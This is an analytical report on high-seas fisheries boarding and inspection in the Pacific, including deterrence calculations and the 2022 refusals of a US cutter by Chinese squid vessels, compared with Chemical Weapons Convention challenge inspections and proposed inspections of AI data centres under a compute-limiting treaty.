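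This calculation assumes that inspectors board each vessel only once a year, that the average rate of allegations since 2008 still applies, and that every vessel in the fleet could be boarded. The last assumption is wrong, since some vessels stay inside national zones. Rates also differ widely between fleets. With each fleet's own rate, the figure for 2024 is about 3.7 per cent for Chinese vessels, 3.6 per cent for Taiwanese vessels and less than 0.1 per cent for Japanese vessels. Including the 2025 inspections would raise Japan's figure to over 1 per cent.

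The chance of catching a vessel that breaks the rules depends on the violation, so it is not 1.7 per cent either. Any competent boarding will reveal that a longliner never carries a de-hooker, so the annual risk of being caught is close to the full 4 per cent. The risk is much closer to zero if the crew throws finned sharks overboard on a single night, because inspectors would have to arrive at almost exactly the right time.

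Economists usually model deterrence by comparing the gain from an offence with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of a boarding × chance that inspectors detect the violation × chance of a sanction × size of the sanction

Suppose an owner gains 50,000 dollars a year by under-reporting the catch. The chance of a boarding is 4 per cent. Assume, for illustration, that inspectors detect the under-reporting half the time and that the flag state punishes half of the cases it receives. The owner has a 1 per cent chance of a penalty each year. A fine of 200,000 dollars, four times the gain, therefore has an expected cost of 2,000 dollars a year. The fine would have to exceed five million dollars to make under-reporting unprofitable.

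The same owner would be much more likely to be caught in the northwest Atlantic, where a vessel can expect about three inspections a year. With the same assumptions about each inspection, the chance that at least one team detects the under-reporting is 88 per cent, and the chance of a penalty is 44 per cent. A fine of about 115,000 dollars would be enough to deter the owner. Ordinary fines can therefore be effective where inspections are frequent, but rare inspections require larger fines than any court is likely to impose for a false logbook.

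The Fish Stocks Agreement requires penalties to take away the profit from a violation and to be severe enough to discourage violations. In the western Pacific example, confiscating the 50,000 dollars would cost the owner an average of 500 dollars a year, so confiscation alone would not be enough. The second requirement is much harder to meet than the first, and becomes harder still as inspections become rarer.

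Delay further weakens the threat of a penalty. A fine paid four years after the boarding is worth less to the flag state and costs the owner less in present terms, and the vessel can usually keep fishing in the meantime. Research on crime has generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the size of the penalty. If fishing masters respond the same way, raising fines will not fully make up for a shortage of patrol ships.

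The simple model cannot fully explain compliance, though. If owners cared only about expected penalties, nearly every vessel in the western and central Pacific would break any rule that cost money to follow, but inspectors alleged no violation in 57 per cent of boardings. They probably missed some violations, but many masters seem to comply for other reasons. Some rules are cheap to follow, the flag state may check its own fleet in port or through satellite tracking, and some masters may think the rules are fair.

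Other checks are weakest where most boardings take place. According to the commission's annual report on its work in 2025, quoted by Ligaiula, gaps in data and monitoring have hindered "in some cases identification of potential violations". The report mentions that observer coverage differs between longliners and purse seiners. For a longliner far from port, a boarding may be the only time all year that an outsider inspects its freezer.

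### Can heavier consequences make up for rare inspections?

Supporters of the present system can reply that fines are only part of what an owner stands to lose. A vessel that is not on the commission's record of fishing vessels has no authority to catch, keep, transfer or land tuna on the high seas, and members must ban it from landing tuna in their ports. The commission also keeps a blacklist of vessels involved in illegal fishing, and its compliance committee reviews the list every year. Losing a licence or being put on the blacklist could cost an owner far more than a fine.

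This increases the possible penalty, but perhaps not by enough. Suppose the owner in the example makes a profit of one million dollars a year from the vessel. A 1 per cent chance of losing a full season then has an expected cost of 10,000 dollars, only a fifth of the gain from under-reporting. For the expected cost to equal the gain, the owner would have to risk losing something worth five million dollars, such as the permanent use of the vessel.

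The threat is somewhat stronger over a longer period. With a 4 per cent chance each year, a vessel has about a one in three chance of being boarded at least once in a decade. An owner who plans to stay in business that long, and who has several vessels and a relationship with a bank, may not want to take the risk, but an owner with one old vessel and a company that can be dissolved next year has much less to lose.

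Severe penalties also depend on the governments that impose them. The flag state decides whether to withdraw a licence, so this penalty is least likely where the flag state is already lenient. Port bans work only if port states apply them. In the 2025 review, France, Ecuador and Nicaragua had still not shown that they met the rule against landings by vessels missing from the record. Few governments would blacklist a vessel for a short tori line or a badly painted call sign, so the threat of blacklisting does little to discourage the most common violations.

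It would be cheaper to make the ordinary consequences quicker and more certain. The Atlantic draft would do this by requiring that a vessel stop fishing after a report of a serious violation, even if a court took years to decide on a fine. But owners who turned out to be innocent would also lose fishing time, so the flag state would need to investigate quickly.

The western and central Pacific commission already has much of the information needed to test whether penalties work. Its case files identify the vessel, the alleged violation and the outcome. Its staff could compare how often sanctioned vessels and similar vessels that received only a warning had violations at their next boarding. With about 100 vessels inspected a year, collecting enough repeat boardings for a clear answer might take several years.

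## What happens when a vessel refuses to be boarded?

The patrol ship normally gives up the boarding and reports the refusal to the flag state. If the master ignores an order to submit, the flag state should suspend the vessel and recall it to port. Refusals seem to be uncommon. The North Pacific commission lists 13 since 2018, with none in 2024 or 2025. The best-documented cases date from August 2022, when three vessels turned away a US Coast Guard cutter in the eastern Pacific. Panama suspended one of them almost four weeks later. The other two were Chinese, and China said it had ordered them to refuse.

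### How often masters refuse

The 13 refusals make up about a tenth of the 134 alleged violations in the North Pacific. NPFC does not say when they happened, but its other tables indicate that all 13 probably date from 2020 to 2022. Refusing a boarding normally counts as a serious violation, and inspectors reported serious violations only in those three years and in 2024 and 2025, when no vessel refused. If so, the refusals account for more than a quarter of the 48 inspections that members reported for 2020 to 2022. The share would be lower if inspectors recorded some refusals in other years as ordinary violations.

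American officers probably met most of these refusals, since they made 35 of the 39 inspections in 2020 and 2021. Chinese vessels received 28 of the 48 inspections, but other fleets received enough of them that the totals do not show which fleets refused.

All three years fell during the pandemic, which China gave as one reason for refusing in the South Pacific. The end of the pandemic may explain why refusals stopped, but the mix of inspecting states also changed.

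NPFC does not report what happened to any of the 13 vessels. A compliance table from NPFC (2026) lists a member questionnaire as the source for checking whether flag states recalled vessels that refused boarding, so the commission seems to depend largely on what flag states tell it.

It is unclear how many refusals the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission has recorded. It has separate entries for refused and cancelled boardings, but either could arguably apply when a master keeps sailing until the patrol decides that boarding would be dangerous. A count of refusals might therefore miss some.

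### The *James* and the squid fleet

The 2022 encounter took place on the high seas near Ecuador's Galápagos Islands, in the area of SPRFMO, the South Pacific organization. Several hundred vessels, mostly Chinese, catch squid there. Fortune's *The real squid game* (2022), an Associated Press investigation, reports that the number of Chinese vessels in the South Pacific grew eightfold from 2009 to 2021, to 476. The US Coast Guard sent the cutter *James* to inspect the fleet during a ten-day patrol in August.

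Officers from the cutter *James* boarded two vessels and reported possible violations on both. Three others sped away, and one of these turned 90 degrees towards the *James*, which had to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Lieutenant Hunter Stowes, the senior law enforcement officer on board, said the vessels mostly "wanted to avoid us" and that the cutter stayed safe throughout. An article in a US military journal, *Combating IUU Fishing in the South American Pacific* (2026), describes the vessel that turned as "attempting to ram the cutter". The sharp turn alone doesn't establish this, because it could also have been a bluff or a clumsy attempt to escape.

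According to a compliance report by SPRFMO (2023), the Chinese-flagged *Zhou Yu 929* and *Pu Yuan 755* refused boarding on 4 August, and the Panamanian-flagged *Yong Hang 3*, a refrigerated carrier that takes fish back to China, refused on 6 August.

Neither government publicised the refusals at first. On 15 September the U.S. Coast Guard (2022) announced its first boardings under SPRFMO's rules and called the operation a success, without mentioning the vessels that had fled. China had protested in writing within days of the encounter, according to US officials quoted by the Associated Press. The matter also came up when China's foreign ministry summoned the American ambassador over US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

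### What each government said about the law

The United States relied on SPRFMO's 2015 boarding measure. On this view, the measure bound China because China was a SPRFMO member, even though it never ratified the Fish Stocks Agreement. The Coast Guard had also told fisheries officials more than a year earlier that it intended to inspect vessels in the area. It had filed pictures of the inspectors' badges and the flag the cutter would fly.

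China's foreign ministry called the American conduct "unsafe, opaque and unprofessional" and the inspections unauthorised. In a fuller legal explanation to SPRFMO, China pointed out that it was not a party to the Agreement and had made a statement on Articles 21 and 22 when it signed. It had also circulated conditions for inspections in August 2015, when SPRFMO's measure took effect. These required patrol ships to be on a register and their governments to give China at least 24 hours' notice, and recommended that inspectors speak Chinese or carry a Chinese questionnaire. China said it had found no American ships registered on SPRFMO's website and had received no advance notice. It also cited the risk of COVID-19 infection. The Coast Guard replied that its boarding team was vaccinated and wore masks and gloves.

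Articles 21 and 22 require neither a register nor advance notice, though China may well have been right that the website listed no patrol ships. China was trying to add these conditions through its own statement, and one member cannot normally change a rule for the others that way. Requiring 24 hours' notice would also have weakened inspections considerably. China wanted that time to check that each inspection was authorised before telling the vessel to cooperate, which would have given China something close to a veto and the crew a day to prepare.

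China told SPRFMO, "my government ordered the fishing vessels to refuse", and argued that the masters were therefore not at fault. The procedure does not cover this situation. It is designed for cases in which a master defies the flag state, and it relies on the flag state to make the master comply.

### Panama's suspension and China's veto

Panama's maritime authorities had ordered the carrier *Yong Hang 3* to cooperate, but it disobeyed. Panama should then have suspended and recalled it immediately, but the carrier kept working in the area until 25 August and left on 30 August. Panama reported the suspension on 1 September, 26 days after the refusal, and lifted it on 29 October. In December, Panama had the carrier removed from SPRFMO's list of authorised vessels and sent the other members a report on the sanction it had imposed. SPRFMO's compliance report does not specify the sanction or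 whether Panama had ordered the carrier to port. The members accepted Panama's explanation and rated Panama compliant.

The two Chinese vessels were still in the area on 30 September, eight weeks after refusing to be boarded. SPRFMO's secretariat listed this as a possible breach by China, but the final entry in the report reads "Commission did not assess this case". The same report lists Chile as non-compliant for sending one catch report four days late.

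The United States then tried to have the vessels blacklisted at SPRFMO's annual meeting in Manta, Ecuador, in February 2023. China blocked the motion by withholding consensus, according to a notice from SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme. The *2023 Annual Report of the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation* (2023) confirms that the final blacklist contained no vessels.

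Blacklisting could have banned the vessels from the region. Without it, the owners of the Chinese vessels seem to have lost nothing, while the owner of the *Yong Hang 3* lost about two months' work in the area and paid whatever penalty Panama imposed. The three vessels had done much the same thing, so the difference in outcome came entirely from their flags.

### The 2023 procedure

At the same meeting, SPRFMO's members adopted their own boarding procedure. FiskerForum's *Improving South Pacific fisheries monitoring and control* (2023) presents it as the culmination of American efforts. China had repeatedly blocked attempts to strengthen the rules, most recently in 2021, when it argued that armed patrols would endanger fishers.

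The new text, SPRFMO's *Conservation and Management Measure for High Seas Boarding and Inspection Procedures* (2023), meets some of China's conditions from 2015.

| China's position in 2015 | Rule since 2023 |
|---|---|
| Only registered patrol ships may board | Accepted, and the secretariat must post the register on its website |
| At least 24 hours' notice to the flag state | Notice "at the earliest possible time" before the boarding, with no minimum |
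| Chinese-speaking inspectors or a Chinese questionnaire (recommended) | Inspectors must do their best to use a language the master understands, and may use a questionnaire in several languages |

China also got the narrow rule on force described earlier, although it does not forbid inspectors from carrying firearms. The United States avoided a fixed notice period and a requirement for the flag state's permission. The procedure for refusals closely follows the western and central Pacific scheme.

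China can now look up the patrol ships, which it previously complained it could not do. But if China again ordered a vessel to refuse boarding, the inspecting state would again have to ask China to punish the vessel for following China's order.

American cutters made their first boardings under the new procedure off Peru in October 2023. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Cutter crews conduct first high-seas boardings* (2023) mentions a squid vessel and a 490-foot carrier, but no refusals. This is weak evidence that every vessel cooperated, because the previous year's announcement omitted three refusals.

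### Why inspectors rarely force their way aboard

The *James* was heavily armed and could probably have stopped a squid vessel, but the legality of doing so was doubtful because Article 22's rule on force is ambiguous. Under the 2023 procedure, inspectors may not use force against a master who simply keeps sailing, though they could act if a vessel turned towards their boat.

A forced boarding would also be dangerous. Inspectors usually cross to the fishing vessel in a small boat and climb a ladder lowered by its crew. If the vessel doesn't slow down and the crew doesn't lower a ladder, the inspectors have to climb a moving hull, perhaps with a hostile crew above them. The inspecting state could also be liable for injuries or damage to the vessel if it went further than was reasonably required.

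*High Seas Boarding and Inspection Schemes*, a paper by campaign groups, says that inspectors rarely invoke the clauses on force, and then usually to defend themselves after boarding. The paper gives no figures, and it was meant to reassure governments that were considering a scheme for the Atlantic. But its account fits what happened in 2022, when the *James* let all three vessels go.

Politics probably mattered as much as safety. When Canada forced its way aboard the Spanish trawler *Estai* in 1995, Canada and Spain both ended up sending warships, even though they were allies. In August 2022, China was firing missiles into the sea off Taiwan. An injured Chinese fisher or a shot across a squid vessel's bow could have turned an inspection into a crisis.

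The inspecting state would gain little in return for these risks. At best it would get evidence of a fishing violation, which it would have to send to the flag state that had told the vessel to refuse. The refusal is already a serious violation, and the patrol can document it without boarding.

The master's choice also depends on how the flag state responds to a refusal. If it suspends vessels that refuse, a master with finned sharks in the freezer may still do better to admit the inspectors, because losing the rest of the season could cost more than a fine. If the flag state does nothing, refusing is the safer choice for any master with something to hide.

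### Complaints against inspectors

Boarding rules are designed to address likely complaints that inspectors harass crews, spoil the catch or single out particular fleets. The South Pacific procedure has safeguards like those in Articles 21 and 22 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, and it also limits each team to the number of inspectors needed.

NPFC's overview of inspections in 2025 mentions no complaints of harassment or spoiled catch, but there may have been some. Masters record their objections in the inspection reports, which NPFC treats as sensitive, and the overview mainly counts what inspectors alleged. An owner whose squid thawed while inspectors searched the freezer might have a good claim, but outsiders probably wouldn't hear of it.

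Chinese vessels have received 157 of the 228 inspections in the North Pacific since 2018, or 69 per cent. In 2025 China's share of inspections matched its share of fishing days almost exactly, which is good evidence that inspectors did not single out its fleet that year. NPFC's overview gives no fishing days for earlier years, so the same comparison isn't possible for them.

China has a stronger point about who carries out the inspections. The United States has made 86 of the 228 inspections, more than any other member, although NOAA Fisheries' *United States Pushes for Stronger Action to Fight Illegal Fishing* (2026) says the country has no fishing vessels active under the commission. Canada, which also had none there in 2025, made another 39. States whose vessels were not exposed to boarding therefore seem to have carried out more than half of the inspections. NOAA Fisheries also lists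 maritime security among the American objectives that the commission's work supports. *Combating IUU Fishing in the South American Pacific* is subtitled "An Opportunity to Counter Chinese Influence Closer to Home", which a Chinese official could cite as evidence that the patrols are partly about rivalry with China.

Mixed motives do not make an inspection unlawful or its findings wrong. A government may send a cutter for strategic reasons, and its inspectors may still measure a net correctly. But mixed motives give the flag state an excuse to dismiss the findings, which is one reason supporters of boarding schemes want inspectors from more countries to take part.

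### China and Russia as inspecting states

China and Russia have started inspecting in the North Pacific. *CCG vessels complete fisheries enforcement patrol in North Pacific Ocean for 2022* (2022), from the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, describes a patrol by the coastguard ships *Changshan* and *Shicheng* that ended on 31 August that year. It was the coastguard's seventh high-seas patrol there and the second since the two ships had registered with NPFC and gained the right to board. NPFC records one Chinese inspection in 2021 and none in 2022, so China apparently reported no inspections from the second patrol. China then made five inspections in 2023, nine in 2024 and ten in 2025. Russia made its first inspections in 2025, with 13 that year.

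One reading is that the fishing states now take part in boarding as a shared scheme, rather than having it imposed on them by the United States and its allies. China objected in 2022 when an American crew tried to board its vessels. It now boards foreign vessels itself under similar rules, so it is harder for it to argue that such inspections are improper in themselves. A Chinese owner may also accept a report from a Russian inspector more easily than one from an American.

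The other reading is that China and Russia are protecting fishing fleets from tougher inspectors. Neither country's officers alleged any violations in 2025, and six of China's ten inspections were of Chinese vessels. A clean inspection can help a vessel's owner, because inspecting states are supposed to consider past results under the two other Pacific schemes. If North Pacific patrols do the same, a vessel that has just passed a Chinese inspection becomes a less obvious target for a Canadian one. Chinese and Russian officers carried out about a third of the inspections of Chinese vessels in 2025 (17 of 53).

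The protective explanation fits China better than Russia. Russia's vessels accounted for less than 1 per cent of the fishing days in 2025, and its officers mostly inspected Chinese vessels. Russia may have reasons to go easy on a close partner, but it has hardly any fleet of its own to protect. Both governments may also want practice at operating far from home, or a say in how others use the scheme. Pairing a Chinese officer with a Canadian one would be a fairly easy way to test the explanation, because each would see what the other chose to report.

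The same rivalry is developing further south. China has yet to report an inspection in the western and central Pacific, but Rhea Moss-Christian, the commission's executive director, told Reuters that Chinese officials had become active in debates over the boarding rules. The commission's procedure requires inspectors only to notify the flag state of a boarding. Reuters wrongly reports that they need its permission each time, a requirement close to what China demanded in the South Pacific.

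Rahari, an official at the agency that runs fisheries enforcement for a group of 18 Pacific island countries, told Reuters that Chinese coastguard inspections could become "very complicated" diplomatically. Taiwan would be the hardest case, because the scheme gives Chinese inspectors no right to board Taiwanese vessels and a Taiwanese master could lawfully refuse them. If the Chinese ship insisted, the commission would face a breach of the rules by China rather than by the master.

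## How do these boardings compare with challenge inspections proposed for AI treaties?

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a site where one treaty member suspects another of cheating. Some proposals for treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) include such inspections, though no AI treaty with inspections is in force. The best-known existing version is in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. No government has ever requested an inspection under that article, while fisheries officers have made more than 1,500 boardings in the western and central Pacific alone, probably mainly because officers can board a vessel without accusing anyone. But an AI data centre is on a state's own territory and holds far more valuable secrets than a fishing vessel, so only some lessons from fishing apply.

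### How a challenge inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit sites that members have declared. In a challenge inspection, they can visit any other place under a member's control.

The accusing state sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the OPCW's director-general and 41-state Executive Council. The director-general checks that the request is complete, chooses the inspectors and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before they reach its border or airport.

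The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it takes a three-quarters vote of the full council, or 31 of its 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. So the inspection goes ahead if as few as 11 members decline to block it. The drafters evidently worried more about the accused state's friends shielding it than about frivolous requests.

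At the site, the accused state must give enough access to settle the question, but it may protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. It may also propose an alternative to full access, usually called managed access, and must then make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish the facts. For example, a factory might cover a machine and let inspectors take samples from the pipe leading out of it. The accuser may ask to send an observer, and if the accused state refuses, the final report will record the refusal.

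The inspection report goes to every member and includes an assessment of how well the accused state cooperated. The council decides whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it considers charging the accuser for some of the cost. The accused state takes part in this review but, unlike a flag state after a boarding, does not decide its own case.

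### Twenty-nine years without a request

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026) found that this was still true in February 2026. Nothing suggests that a member requested one later that year, even though there was an obvious candidate for one.

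The United States accuses Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in 2024. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Sudan set up a national committee, which said in July 2026 that it had found no evidence. The American ambassador replied that "domestic bureaucratic mechanisms are not a substitute" for independent verification and called on Sudan to give the OPCW full access. Sudan said it had invited American experts to investigate on site and had received no answer.

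The United States added sanctions, but Flatoff's account mentions no request for a challenge inspection. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Russian state news report, says the OPCW's new head stated in late November that the organisation had offered Sudan technical help and that some members had asked for clarification under Article IX. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) shows that the council was still examining the allegations a week later. Sudan has a seat on that council until May 2027, although it could not vote on a challenge inspection of its own territory.

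A state can also request clarification, which is a milder step than requesting a challenge inspection. The accused state has ten days to answer, and if the requesting state is not satisfied, it can ask for more information, a group of experts and eventually a special session of the council. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia a request on 5 March 2026. Russia answered eight days later, and France wrote to the council again in May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). An accused state can meet the ten-day deadline by sending a letter, much as a flag state can meet its three-day deadline by promising to investigate.

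Stricker, who works for a Washington think tank that campaigns for pressure on Iran, gives two main reasons why nobody has gone further. The accused state might refuse to let the inspectors in, or it might retaliate by demanding inspections of the accuser. The treaty obliges every member to admit the inspectors, but the OPCW cannot force its way into a factory, and a public refusal would show how little it could do.

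Members have also found other ways to investigate. OPCW teams have carried out special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The organisation's staff cannot start an investigation on their own (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025), so each mission needed a request or a decision by member states. Many such missions visit the site of an attack at the invitation of the victim's government. Samples from a Ukrainian trench can prove that soldiers were exposed to a chemical, but collecting them doesn't give inspectors access to a Russian laboratory.

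In April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria a week after an attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Apparently even governments ready to use force saw little point in requesting one.

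An unused right to request inspections can still deter cheating, because a state planning a secret factory has to consider that inspectors might come. Nobody can measure how often this has happened. It did not deter Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, OPCW investigations proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The longer members go without requesting an inspection, the less a cheating state has to fear one.

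### What the AI proposals would do

Companies train advanced AI models by running enormous calculations on thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months. Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty focus on these chips, because they are expensive, come from few suppliers and use a lot of electricity. Governments would find algorithms and data much harder to track.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would ban training runs that use more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². It suggests that any group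 of chips exceeding the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, be allowed only in monitored facilities.

 Challenge inspections are one way to find chips that somebody has hidden. The draft rules appear in If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, on the website of a 2025 book that makes the institute's case. They would work as follows:

- A member asks for an inspection, or the new treaty agency's own analysts find credible signs of dangerous activity.
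- A majority of the agency's executive council approves the inspection.
- The state where the site is located grants access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from the agency or another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
- Agency staff whom both the accuser and the accused have approved carry out the inspection, and they pass on only what is relevant to the treaty.
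- Each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year, unless a majority of the council changes the limit.

An OPCW chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object, while an AI inspection would need a majority in favour. Scher and colleagues propose that the council start with two members, the United States and China. A majority would then require both votes, and Article X does not bar the accused state from voting, so on a plain reading each could at first veto an inspection on its own territory. If a third member joined, the other two could approve an inspection over the accused state's objection.

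The draft improves on the chemical weapons model in one respect, because the agency's analysts can raise a case themselves and no government has to make the first accusation. The analysts can use satellite images, intelligence from members or reports from whistleblowers, whom the draft protects from retaliation. Several governments may still have to vote for an inspection.

The annual limit would protect states from harassment, but it would also restrict what inspectors could find. Suppose intelligence agencies have listed 100 suspicious buildings in one country, and one of them contains an illegal cluster of chips. If inspectors visit 20 of the buildings in a given year, chosen at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If the cluster is used for an illegal training run that lasts a month, and the inspections are evenly spaced, the chance of catching the run in progress is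 under 2 per cent. The inspections would be of little use without good intelligence, which would improve these odds a lot.

Negotiators would probably argue over the number 20 for reasons largely unrelated to such calculations. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones requiring inspections.

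Researchers at a workshop run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre proposed that some anomalies in computing activity should automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no state would have to accuse another (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). Their plan would start with a global monitoring network that collects data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites and investigate anomalies elsewhere.

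Some argue that governments do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. This is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the chemical weapons record, because governments have not requested inspections of states without such patrons either.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious work. The suggested scheme relies on special monitoring hardware in data centres and on a jointly checked facility that could analyse sensitive information without revealing it.

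Challenge inspections for AI treaties remain hypothetical. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in late 2025 that there was "not yet political will" for the agreement they proposed, and Daley was still writing about what might happen in August 2026.

### What inspectors would check in a data centre

Inspectors would start by counting the chips. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification adds that they could examine chips for tampering, audit the site's security and install cameras for continuous monitoring. States could do this almost immediately with existing technology.

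Counting is useful because the number of chips limits how fast anyone can train a model. Assume that each H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second. The time needed to reach the proposed ban at 10²⁴ operations is then:

time = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second)

A banned run would take about five years on 16 chips, 29 days on a thousand and about three days on ten thousand. So an inspector who finds 16 chips where the owner declared 16 can be fairly confident that nobody there has just completed a banned run. At a site with ten thousand chips, a count only shows that a banned run is possible.

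Inspectors would need records to learn what the chips have been doing. A data centre could log its work, and inspectors could re-run a sample of the logged calculations on hardware that both sides trust. They could also check power use and the traffic between chips, since large training runs require very fast connections. Most chips that train models can also run finished ones for customers, so an owner could always claim that the chips were only running finished models.

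A computing log is in one way better evidence than a fishing logbook, because inspectors can repeat a calculation but not a day's fishing. However, re-running the logged work does not reveal work left out of the log. To find that, inspectors would have to compare the log with the site's electricity use or with what its chips could have done in the time. Fisheries inspectors face a similar problem with fish that the crew threw back earlier in the trip.

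Inspectors can already count chips, but proving that millions of calculations followed a rule takes equipment that data centres don't yet have. This is why MIRI can be optimistic about inspections today while Harack and colleagues are not.

### Who inspects under arms-control treaties

Fisheries boarding is a form of party-on-party inspection, in which one member's officers inspect another member. This is also the most common arrangement in arms control. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015, using a database at the same Uppsala centre. States inspect each other directly in 95 per cent of the mechanisms in two-party agreements (58 of 61) and 53 per cent of those in larger agreements. International bodies carry out the rest. In the larger agreements, 26 per cent of the mechanisms use a body created by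 the treaty and 21 per cent use an existing one.

International bodies run only 21 per cent of the mechanisms in the data but are responsible for nine of the 13 challenge verifications. If each of the 13 belongs to a separate mechanism, about 43 per cent of the mechanisms run by international bodies allow challenges, compared with 5 per cent of those run by the parties. States seem to prefer a neutral body when an inspection begins with an accusation.

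These figures describe what negotiators agreed to, and what inspectors later did may be quite different. A treaty can provide for challenge inspections that never take place, as happened with chemical weapons. The two Uppsala papers also came out of a short research sprint, and one counts 31 agreements in the database while the other counts 33. They are good evidence of a broad pattern, but they only weakly support the claim that international bodies make challenge inspections work.

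Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing AI laboratories under two-party agreements, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate from the start, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. The fisheries commission for the western and central Pacific is a partial counterexample. It has 26 members and leaves inspections to whichever of them send ships, though two members make three quarters of the boardings.

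### The three systems compared

The table compares boarding with the chemical weapons procedure and the MIRI draft. The entries on secrets are partly judgment, while the others come from the rules and records.

| | High-seas boarding | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | MIRI draft for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None needed | A member's request, unless three quarters of the council block it | Credible information and a majority of the council |
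| Who inspects | Another member's officers | OPCW team chosen by the director-general | Agency staff approved by both sides |
| Notice | Often minutes for the master; no waiting period for the flag state | At least 12 hours before arrival in the country | Access within 24 hours |
| Place | A vessel outside any state's territory | Any place under a member's control | A suspected site in a member's territory |
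| Secrets at stake | Fishing positions and catches | Industrial processes and military sites | AI models, training methods, and military or intelligence work |
| Frequency | From 4% of vessels a year to three inspections per vessel | None since 1997 | At most 20 a year per country |
| Who judges the result | The flag state | The Executive Council | Inspectors report to the executive council |
| Penalty | A warning, fine or lost licence, if the flag state imposes one | Lost voting rights, collective sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council | Sanctions and visa bans, then possibly action to disrupt the project |

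The Uppsala researchers and Daley compare AI with arms control. The comparisons with fishing below are inferences from the boarding record, except where a source is cited.

### Inspections that accuse nobody

Boarding requires no suspicion, so the flag state's government doesn't have to answer a charge in front of every other member. A state that requests a challenge inspection formally questions whether another government is keeping its word, and it risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. This is probably the best explanation for why boardings are in regular use and challenge inspections are not.

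The contrast is not entirely fair, because there are thousands of fishing vessels and many small rules to break, while few states are likely to have a secret chemical weapons programme. Routine inspections are also common on land. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. That averages a little over two per facility, not far below the rate for trawlers off Newfoundland. States will evidently accept frequent visits to sensitive sites on their own soil if everyone expects them.

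An AI treaty could therefore make routine visits to large declared data centres the normal form of inspection. If inspectors already visited each site several times a year, they could also return early to a suspicious one without anyone having to announce an accusation. Fisheries patrols likewise make no accusation when they use satellite tracks to choose which vessels to board.

Routine visits only work if inspectors know where to go. A patrol aircraft can spot an unregistered vessel on the open sea, but a hidden cluster of chips may be inside an ordinary warehouse. An AI treaty would still need some kind of challenge inspection for undeclared sites.

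Automatic triggers might make challenge inspections easier to start, but they would have to be accurate. Suppose a network monitors 500 sites in one country and tests each once a day. If the test wrongly raises an alarm one time in a thousand, there will be about 180 false alarms a year, nine times the MIRI draft's limit of 20. Staying within that limit would require a false-alarm rate of no more than about one in 9,000. Designers could achieve this by ignoring weaker signals, but they would then miss more real violations.

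Governments would also argue about where to set the threshold, just as they now argue about whom to accuse. An automatic alarm also would not ensure that inspectors get in. When China told its squid vessels to refuse an American cutter in 2022, the inspectors did not get aboard, even though they did not have to accuse anyone first.

### Strict and lenient inspectors

The results of boardings depend partly on which state sends the inspectors. If American and Chinese teams inspected AI data centres separately, each government could blame the other's inspectors whenever it disliked a result.

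That is an argument for a common staff, or at least for common methods. In work on arms control, Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. Inspectors counting chips would have less discretion than fisheries inspectors deciding whether a badly painted call sign is worth reporting. They would need more judgment to decide whether a pattern of electricity use looked like training.

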